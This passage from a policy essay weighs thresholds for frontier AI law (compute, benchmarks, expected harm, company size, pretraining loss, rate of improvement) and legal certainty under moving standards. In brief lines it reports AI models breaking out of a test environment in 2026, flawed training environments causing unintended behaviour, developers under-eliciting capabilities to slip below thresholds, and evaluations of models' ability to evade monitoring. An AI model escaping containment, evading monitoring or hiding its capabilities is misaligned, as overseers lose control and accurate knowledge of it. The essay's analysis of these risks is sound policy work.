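| Rate of improvement | No | For sudden acceleration | By timing releases | Only if someone updates the baseline |

### Distance from the best current model

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would adjust automatically, but developers would need to know how much compute their rivals used. A law could avoid that problem by using public test results to measure how far a model's abilities fall short of the most capable models. The AI Act similarly defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, though it doesn't say how close a model has to come.

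Suppose a law covers every model within 10 points of the highest score on a public index of ability. The best model scores 160, so the threshold is 150, and the law covers Company B's model, which scores 153. On Monday a rival releases a model that scores 165. The threshold rises to 155, and on Tuesday Company B no longer has to report incidents or pay outside evaluators, although its model hasn't changed. If the rival withdraws its new model a month later because of a dangerous flaw, the threshold falls back to 150 and Company B's duties return overnight, perhaps after it has dismissed its evaluators.

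A law that ties obligations to a model's rank stays focused on the leaders without any official having to act, but rank doesn't show how dangerous a model is. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites a trend in which the best models have gained about 16.6 points a year. A model 10 points behind the leader is therefore about as capable as the best model was seven months earlier. Exempting it makes sense only if seven months is enough for everyone else to learn to cope with models that capable.

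A regulator could make the threshold more predictable by calculating it once a year, publishing it in January and applying it from July. The law could also keep covering a model for at least a year after its release. Developers would have six months' notice, and the regulator would only have to do arithmetic. However, the threshold would lag behind a sudden advance by up to a year and a half.

### Test results, and how a benchmark wears out

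Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for a model's ability, so they could instead tie obligations to direct measurements of ability. During training, a developer can test unfinished versions and make forecasts, but it can't test the finished model until training ends. That is too late to decide whether the developer must protect the model against theft during training.

Tests also stop being useful. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, was for years a standard benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, where random guessing would earn 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

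A 2023 law covering models that scored at least 86% would have applied to GPT-4 and its closest rivals. Within a few years, it would also have applied to many ordinary models. Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because later models could only raise the top score from 86% to 93%.

The reason is partly mathematical. A common way to model test results is

share of correct answers = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

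A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty gets half the answers right. If its ability rises by one unit, its score rises to 73%. For a model already four units above the test's difficulty, the same improvement raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that faulty questions or random variation can easily hide. Researchers call such a test saturated, and a regulator that relies on it has to choose a new one.

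The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by using a common scale developed by Ho and colleagues. The scale relies on item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together, so researchers can add a hard new test when an old one becomes too easy. A threshold of 150 points would therefore keep its meaning for longer than a threshold of 86% on MMLU.

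But the score depends on who compiles the index. Anthropic uses its own version, with about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. A law would have to specify whose index counts, and whoever chose the tests could affect which companies the law binds. Pennsylvania's supreme court objected to a medical association having a similar power to rewrite the guide for assessing disability. A general index can also hide a specific danger, since a model with a middling average may be excellent at breaking into computers.

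### From dangerous abilities to expected harm

Developers run separate tests for specific dangers. In one kind of test for biological weapons, described by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without a model's help, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Many developers name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards.

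AI companies set different safety thresholds for their models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyberattack thresholds of three leading companies. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's two thresholds depend on what the model can do. Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks as a threshold category from the February 2026 version of its policy, though it still ran tests. If a law held each company to its own threshold, the same model could trigger extra safeguards at one company and none at another.

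To put the thresholds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack.

In an invented example, criminals try an attack 10,000 times a year. It succeeds 1% of the time, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, expected harm rises to $60 million, an increase of $40 million. The method then adjusts this increase for how the developer releases the model. If only vetted customers have access and exposure is a quarter of what it would be with public access, the added harm is $10 million. If anyone can download the model and exposure doubles, the added harm is $80 million. A developer can therefore reduce its duties by restricting access,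 which is a useful incentive.

A small gain in a model's reliability at each step can greatly raise its chance of completing a long task. Anterola and colleagues take some of their evidence from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. If an attacker had to complete 32 steps in a row, a model that managed each step 95% of the time, given that it had completed the earlier ones, would finish the whole attack in 19% of attempts (0.95^32). At 98% per step, it would finish in 52%. Such a gain can take a model from well below a legal limit to well above it, and the developer may not foresee this from the previous model's results.

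The dollar figures are also very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. A model that increases cybercrime by 1% would add $5 billion of harm on the first estimate, but $166 million counting only reported losses. If the limit were $1 billion, the choice of baseline would determine whether the model exceeded it. The paper treats the FBI figure as a lower bound and presents its own parameters as illustrations. For biological weapons, it finds the evidence too limited to set a number.

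Developers can make a model appear to fall below a capability threshold by putting little effort into drawing out what it can do. Outside evaluators with enough access could catch much of this, but the science of evaluation is still immature. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in a 2025 call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected of them.

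### Regulating companies instead of models

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, proposed aiming frontier AI law at large developers rather than at models or uses. It didn't present this as the only way to regulate AI, and it left aside narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims.

A company's size rarely changes during a training run, so the company knows early whether the law applies. The company's duties can also cover what happens before a release. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, it was unclear whether the AI Act covered models still being tested. A company's duty to keep its laboratory secure would apply even if the model was never going to be sold.

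Size is only loosely connected to risk, though. A bank or carmaker may spend heavily on AI that poses no risk of catastrophe, while a small company may build something dangerous. The latter becomes easier as training gets more efficient. If efficiency improved sixfold each year and the price of computing stayed the same, an ability that costs $360 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years. A spending threshold would then miss more and more developers of dangerous models.

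Supporters of tying obligations to company size can reply that large companies usually reach a new ability first, so regulators learn about the danger from them before small companies catch up. That helps only if regulators then act on the small companies. Combining size with a compute threshold, as California does, spares large companies with harmless AI but makes it easier for small, efficient developers to avoid the obligations.

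Companies could try to stay below a size threshold by moving their AI research into a separate firm. California blocks the simplest version of this by counting affiliates. Like any other threshold, a size threshold also needs updating, because inflation and the growth of the industry push more companies over a fixed sum every year.

### Counting users

Under the AI Act, the Commission considers a model's reach, among other criteria, when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission also considers the number of registered individual users, but the Act sets no threshold for that number.

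The EU's Digital Services Act ties obligations to reach more directly. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission must adjust this threshold by delegated act if the population changes by 5% or more. Platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, and they have four months to comply after the Commission designates them. Companies can easily predict how the threshold will move because populations change slowly.

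Tying obligations to reach makes sense for harms that grow with the number of people exposed, such as bad medical advice. Reach is a poor guide to the danger of a cyberattack, because an attacker needs only one account, or of a model that escapes during testing, when it may have no users. Users are also hard to count. A developer that sells access to other companies may not know how many people use their apps, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that anyone can download and copy. A developer could also keep its count of registered users down by letting people use a model without an account.

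### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that comes from training itself in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next.

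If a model gave the right answer a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, its loss is

(−ln 0.5 − ln 0.25) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.04.

A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 1.04 is equivalent to a perplexity of e^1.04 ≈ 2.8, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely options.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. The proposal would cap development, but a law could use the same limits to decide which models carry extra duties.

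Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects gains in training efficiency. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the operations, its compute falls tenfold while its loss stays the same. A developer can also monitor the loss during pretraining and stop training before the loss reaches a threshold.

OpenAI published loss measurements for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) doubts this but notes that the sample is small, as OpenAI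 admits.

### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces the figures behind his argument, with ability measured on Anthropic's internal index:

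| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If extra duties applied to every model with a loss below 0.89, they would cover GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

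Ivanov estimated how much this matters by studying 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. A cap on loss would therefore at most halve the speed of progress (the confidence interval for the share remaining is 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, which might put much more effort into reinforcement learning if they could no longer improve their pretraining.

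Kaplan considers that shift dangerous in itself. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A cap on loss could push developers towards the stage of training that is more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss is infinite even though it may be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a developer could use subtler ones, such as splitting text into pieces in an odd way. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps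 retrain the model briefly to reveal hidden abilities.

For now, companies can't compare their loss figures because each measures loss on its own data. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a common dataset. They support a cap despite its flaws, if a reasonable third party enforces it, but they worry that companies would keep discovering better methods they couldn't use yet. If the cap were lifted or a company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump.

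These objections are weaker if crossing the threshold only means more testing and reporting. A developer would lose less by crossing it, so it would have less reason to distort its training. But the threshold would still miss a model like o3.

### How fast models are improving

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last of these worries many researchers because AI systems that improve their successors could make progress too fast for anyone to supervise. Anterola and colleagues propose to measure AI progress, establish its normal rate, and check whether a new model breaks the trend. They don't try to calculate expected harm because no single attack or accident captures the danger. They think a threshold based on this trend would cover what all three companies' policies already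 say about automated research.

For example, suppose the best models normally gain 16 points a year on an ability index, and a law sets the limit at twice that rate, or 32 points a year. If the best model scores 150 in January, the expected score for July is 158. A new model that scores 160 in July is slightly ahead of the trend but within the limit. A score of 168 would be a gain of 18 points in half a year, or 36 a year, which exceeds the limit.

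The result depends heavily on which years count as normal. OpenAI's loss in 2026 broke sharply with its trend when compared with 2022 to 2025. Recalculating the baseline every year would defeat part of the purpose, because the faster rate of 2026 would soon become normal and the same speed in 2027 would trigger nothing. With a fixed baseline, a regulator can detect continued acceleration, but someone has to decide when the baseline is out of date.

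A developer can't know in advance whether it will break the trend, because that depends on how well its training goes and on what its rivals release first. It could also release a large improvement in three smaller steps to stay under the limit, unless the law counts models it uses only internally. And steady progress can eventually produce a dangerous model without breaking the trend. A rate limit therefore works better for triggering an official review than for deciding which companies a law covers.

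### What Congress has proposed

Six members of the House, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would have tied obligations to compute and company size, starting with models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could have adjusted the thresholds by rule (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Large developers would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the very largest would also have had to hire licensed outside auditors. The sponsors wanted oversight to vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

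This design resembles California's, except that an agency could change the number without waiting for the legislature. This power would be more useful if the agency could also change the metric, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December, none of which had become law: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

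The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The coverage threshold matters most under a bill like this, because a model just above it has to wait for a licence while one just below it can be released immediately. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a badly placed threshold would harm developers less, though it could still leave a dangerous model without an outside audit.

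The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a rate-of-improvement test. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. The limits could change without a new act of Congress. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though an emergency power to halt development would apply almost immediately. At the rate METR measured, models could by then complete software tasks 32 times as long, so any definition of a frontier model that Congress fixed when it passed the bill would need revising before most of the duties began.

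## Can firms predict what a moving standard will demand?

A company that plans to spend two years developing an AI model needs to know what the law requires now and when and how that may change. A vague duty, such as following the state of the art, leaves the company unsure what to do today. A precise number removes that doubt but gives little protection if the government changes it suddenly. Courts have accepted a good deal of vagueness in rules for specialists but have sometimes been stricter about sudden changes.

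### How clear does a law have to be?

In EU law, the principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear, precise and predictable in their effects, especially if they can have negative consequences for people or businesses. The European Convention on Human Rights contains a related guarantee for criminal law, under which a person must be able to work out what conduct is punishable from the wording of the offence and, if necessary, court rulings on it.

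In *Case of Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to the conviction of Michel Cantoni, a supermarket manager. A court had fined him 10,000 francs for selling vitamin C, antiseptic alcohol and other products that local pharmacists thought only they could sell. French law defined a medicinal product partly by whether the seller presented it as treating or preventing disease. Cantoni argued that nobody could tell in advance which products this covered, and French appeal courts had indeed disagreed about vitamin C. The government replied that a complete list was impossible because there were thousands of products and the number changed almost daily.

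The judges unanimously found no violation. They accepted that many laws have to be somewhat vague to keep pace with changing circumstances, as long as they are clear in the large majority of cases. How clear a law must be also depends on its subject and on whom it addresses. The court expects professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of their work, and to get legal advice if necessary. A lawyer could have warned Cantoni, because France's highest court had consistently ruled against sellers in his position since at least 1957.

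American courts can strike down a law as too vague under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required contractors on public projects to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality" or face fines or prison. This was a moving standard because the required wage would have risen with the market. But contractors could only guess which of several wages was current and how far the locality extended. The court contrasted these phrases with technical terms that people in a trade understand well.

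In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that economic regulation can be less precise than other laws because businesses can consult the law before they act and can often ask an agency what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness when penalties are civil rather than criminal, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe.

A frontier AI developer employs specialists and lawyers, so it would struggle to persuade a court that "state of the art" is too vague to follow. But fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Court of Human Rights has treated large competition fines as criminal in nature, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires offences to be foreseeable. No court has yet interpreted the AI Act's phrase, whereas Cantoni's lawyer could have read decades of consistent rulings. A fine would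 therefore be easier to defend if the AI Office had first told companies which methods it considered inadequate.

### A clear rule that changed overnight

Hungarian amusement arcades paid a fixed monthly tax on each slot machine. Parliament raised the tax fivefold, to 500,000 forints, from 1 November 2011, and the new rate applied from the first monthly payment after the law's publication. According to the operators, the tax rules had not changed for nearly twenty years before that. They said that an average machine in one type of arcade earned 200,000 forints a month, so it would now lose 300,000 even before other costs.

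Parliament also told operators to connect their machines to a central server by January 2013, and some spent money preparing. In October 2012 it banned slot machines outside casinos instead. The arcades' licences lapsed without compensation the day after the ban entered into force.

In *Berlington Hungary and Others* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a business can't rely on the law never changing, but can challenge the way a change is introduced. A legislature that revokes licences must give their holders either enough time to adapt or reasonable compensation. The court left the Hungarian courts to apply these principles. The gambling operators later won claims against the state, according to their law firm's account in CEE Legal Matters, *Szabo Kelemen and Partners Successful for Gambling Operators in Claim for Damages*.

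In September 2011, a Hungarian arcade owner knew exactly what the tax was but didn't know it was about to rise fivefold. By contrast, a hospital can't say exactly which security measures the GDPR requires, but a measure usually becomes outdated over several years, which gives the hospital time to replace it. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, argues that large swings between certainty and uncertainty are probably worse than steady, moderate uncertainty. The arcades' experience supports this, since the operators had invested based on rules that then disappeared.

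An agency can also suddenly change what a vague rule requires by reinterpreting it. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings that two television networks had broadcast indecent material. The Federal Communications Commission had adopted a stricter policy on brief swearing and nudity only after the programmes aired, so the networks had no fair notice. By the same logic, the AI Office should judge a company's tests by the methods known at the time.

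The AI Act's compute threshold is as precise as the Hungarian tax, and the Act doesn't require a transition period when the Commission changes the threshold. A developer whose model suddenly came under stricter duties could cite the Berlington ruling, but its case would be weaker than the arcades' because it would not lose a licence and could usually keep selling the model.

### Why uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little

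Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled how a company behaves when it doesn't know where a court will draw the line. The company chooses a level of risk, *x*. A higher *x* brings it more benefit, *B*(*x*), but causes more expected harm to others, *L*(*x*). If the court decides that *x* was too high, the company pays for all the harm. With *F*(*x*) as the probability of that decision, the company's expected gain is

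*P*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*).

Taking more care reduces both the harm a company may have to pay for and the chance that it will have to pay at all. The second effect can push the company into taking more care than is worthwhile. But if the company has some chance of escaping liability, it ignores part of the harm it causes, which pushes it towards taking too little care.

Suppose an AI company can choose basic, standard or extensive safety testing. All the amounts below are invented and in millions of euros.

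| | Basic | Standard | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | 10 | 28 | 38 |
| Expected harm to others | 60 | 40 | 32 |
| Total cost to society | 70 | 68 | 70 |
| Chance of liability, narrow uncertainty | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Company's expected cost, narrow uncertainty | 52 | 40 | 38 |
| Chance of liability, wide uncertainty | 55% | 45% | 40% |
| Company's expected cost, wide uncertainty | 43 | 46 | 50.8 |

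Standard testing is best for society because its total cost is lowest. If the company knew that courts required exactly standard testing, it would choose it, pay 28 and face no liability.

With narrow uncertainty, there is a 30% chance that the court will accept basic testing, a 40% chance that it will require standard testing and a 30% chance that it will require extensive testing. Standard testing now has an expected cost to the company of 28 + 0.3 × 40 = 40, while extensive testing costs 38 and removes the risk of liability. The company therefore chooses extensive testing and takes too much care, even though the court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

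With wide uncertainty, there is a 45% chance that the court will accept basic testing and a 40% chance that it will reject even extensive testing. The court requires exactly standard testing in 10% of cases and extensive testing in the remaining 5%. Moving from basic to standard testing costs the company another 18 but lowers its expected liability by only 15, from 33 to 18. Extra care no longer makes much difference to the verdict, so the company chooses basic testing, which is too little.

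These results assume that a company found careless pays for all the harm. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady argued that it should pay only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998) retells Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. If the fence is a foot too low, its owner pays for injuries from balls that a proper fence would have stopped, but not from balls that would have flown over a proper fence anyway.

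Under that rule, narrow uncertainty also leads to too little care. A company that chose standard testing would have a 30% chance of paying 8, the extra harm that extensive testing would have prevented, so its expected cost would be 30.4. With basic testing, its expected cost would be only 26.4 (10 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 28).

Courts can easily separate the two kinds of cricket ball, but they could rarely tell whether an extra month of testing would have prevented a particular cyberattack. Schwartz notes that courts often ignore the distinction when it is hard to make, which suggests that AI companies could face full liability. In that case, companies will usually take too much care unless courts' views differ greatly. A company that dislikes risk will take even more, as Calfee and Craswell show. But Schwartz found no evidence on how often courts make such mistakes or how companies respond, so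 we can't tell from the model how strong these incentives are in practice.

Uncertainty can hurt a company even if it barely changes how the company behaves. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, consider regulators who concentrate on the worst violations. A company is more likely to be penalised if the standard proves much stricter than it expected, because it then looks like a serious offender, but it gains nothing from far exceeding a standard that proves much more lenient. This helps explain why large companies sometimes prefer a clear rule to a vague one that might demand less.

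### How courts judge data security under the GDPR

In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on more than six million people. Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that criminals would misuse her data. A Bulgarian court rejected her claim, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

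Her appeal led to case C-340/21, which the EU's highest court decided in December 2023, five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. According to *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), a legal commentary, this was the court's first judgment specifically on those requirements.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires organisations to reduce risks rather than eliminate them. National courts must first identify how likely a breach was and how much harm it could do, then decide whether the measures suited that risk, considering the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the data. They must examine what the organisation did and how well it worked, as well as what it planned.

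The organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, so it may lose in court despite good security if its records are poor. It can use an approved code of conduct or a certificate as evidence. An expert's report isn't always necessary, for example if an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures. A favourable report doesn't automatically settle the case.

The court also held that fear of misuse can itself count as damage (court press release, *Cybercrime*, 2023). If all six million people had proved such damage and received 1,000 leva each, the agency would have owed more than €3 billion. Guessing wrong about a vague security duty can therefore be very expensive, although most victims never sue.

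### Could the companies that paid fines have known?

The data protection authority of Lower Saxony, a German state, fined an online retailer €65,500 for running shop software that had been out of date since 2014 at the latest. The software's maker no longer supplied security updates and had warned customers to stop using that version. The shop also protected passwords with an old method that attackers could easily defeat. The retailer could see that its security fell below the state of the art without knowing exactly where that standard began.

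British Airways could also have known what the standard required. In 2018 attackers entered its network through a supplier's login that lacked multi-factor protection, and stole data on more than 400,000 people. Britain's data protection authority found that suitable protection was available at reasonable cost, some of it already built into the airline's operating system. The size of the fine was much harder to predict. In 2019 the authority said it intended to fine the airline £183 million, but in October 2020, after hearing the airline's arguments and making some allowance for the pandemic, it fined it £20 million.

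The German telecoms company 1&1 had a better excuse for misjudging what the law required. In 2019 the federal data protection commissioner fined it €9.55 million because callers could obtain a customer's information by giving only the customer's name and date of birth. A court in Bonn agreed that this check was too weak to comply with the law, but reduced the fine to €900,000, partly because there were no binding rules on how call centres should identify callers and the authorities hadn't previously objected to the method.

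These decisions suggest that a vague duty can be predictable enough when a company falls far below common practice. Regulators have good reason to pursue the clearest failures first, so the decisions give little guidance to a hospital deciding whether to adopt post-quantum encryption early. AI companies have less assurance that following common practice is enough, because the Code of Practice often requires them to use methods beyond best practice. A company that does what all its competitors do may still fall short.

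### What would make a moving standard more predictable?

| Tool | What a company can predict | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | Which methods an authority will normally accept | Somebody has to write the standard, and companies may follow it after better methods appear |
| Advance ruling | Whether a particular plan complies | Regulators' time, and refusals in close cases |
| Transition period | When it must comply with a change | The old rule stays in force in the meantime |
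| Scheduled review | When the standard may change | The standard may become outdated between reviews |
| Published trigger for revision | Which events will start a review or change the standard | Developments that nobody listed may go unnoticed |
| Protection for existing products | How long it can sell what it already sells | Older and riskier products stay on the market |

A presumption of conformity is the strongest protection against a vague duty, because the authority has to show why following the standard wasn't enough. A GDPR certificate is weaker, since it is only one piece of evidence. Either can give a firm a reason to stop improving. Schmitz therefore argues that certification bodies should check whether an organisation keeps up with technical progress, which would make a certificate more reliable as evidence but more expensive to keep.

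Advance rulings are useful where no standard exists. Under the GDPR, an organisation must consult the data protection authority before processing personal data in a way that would remain high-risk despite its precautions. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give advice, and can take six more in complex cases. The AI Act lets companies develop AI systems in "regulatory sandboxes" under a regulator's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines, but must still pay for any damage it causes.

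But officials are often cautious about approving anything in advance. Baker and Raskolnikov assume that a regulator approves plans that easily meet the standard but tends to reject those that barely meet it. If it thinks the law requires 100 hours of testing, it may approve a plan for 130 and refuse one for 105, although both comply. Companies would then do extra testing simply to get approval. The regulator also needs enough experts to answer quickly, and it has to state how long its answer remains valid, because a test that is state of the art in January may not be by December.

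A transition period can be set to suit the work it protects. Six months' notice of a new compute threshold, for example, would let most developers finish a training run already under way. A year would be easier for them, but if the length of software tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, it would grow about tenfold in that time. A shorter period for reporting duties than for duties that require new safeguards would reduce the downside of waiting, since a company can usually fill in a form sooner than it can rebuild its security.

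Scheduled reviews let companies plan around a known date if the regulator keeps to it. The EPA has missed many of its deadlines for eight-year reviews, and companies then have to guess when the delayed review will finish. A review every six months keeps a standard more current than one every two years, but it also creates four times as many chances for the rules to change.

A published trigger can start a review sooner. For example, the Commission could announce that it will review the compute threshold whenever the number of models above it doubles. Developers could follow the count and see a review coming, although they wouldn't know its result. But the trigger only works if it measures the right thing, and a count of models above 10^26 operations would have missed the capable Claude models that Anthropic trained with less compute. The Commission would therefore also need the power to start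 a review without waiting for the trigger.

Exempting existing products from new rules gives companies the most security against change, but it also encourages them to release products early to avoid stricter rules. The AI Act exempts many high-risk systems already on the market. A time limit on the exemption would reduce this incentive. If a new security duty covered new models immediately and existing ones after a year, a developer could still recover some of its investment, and customers would know how long the weaker protection would last. A model that anyone can download is harder to deal with, because copies will remain in use after the developer stops offering it.
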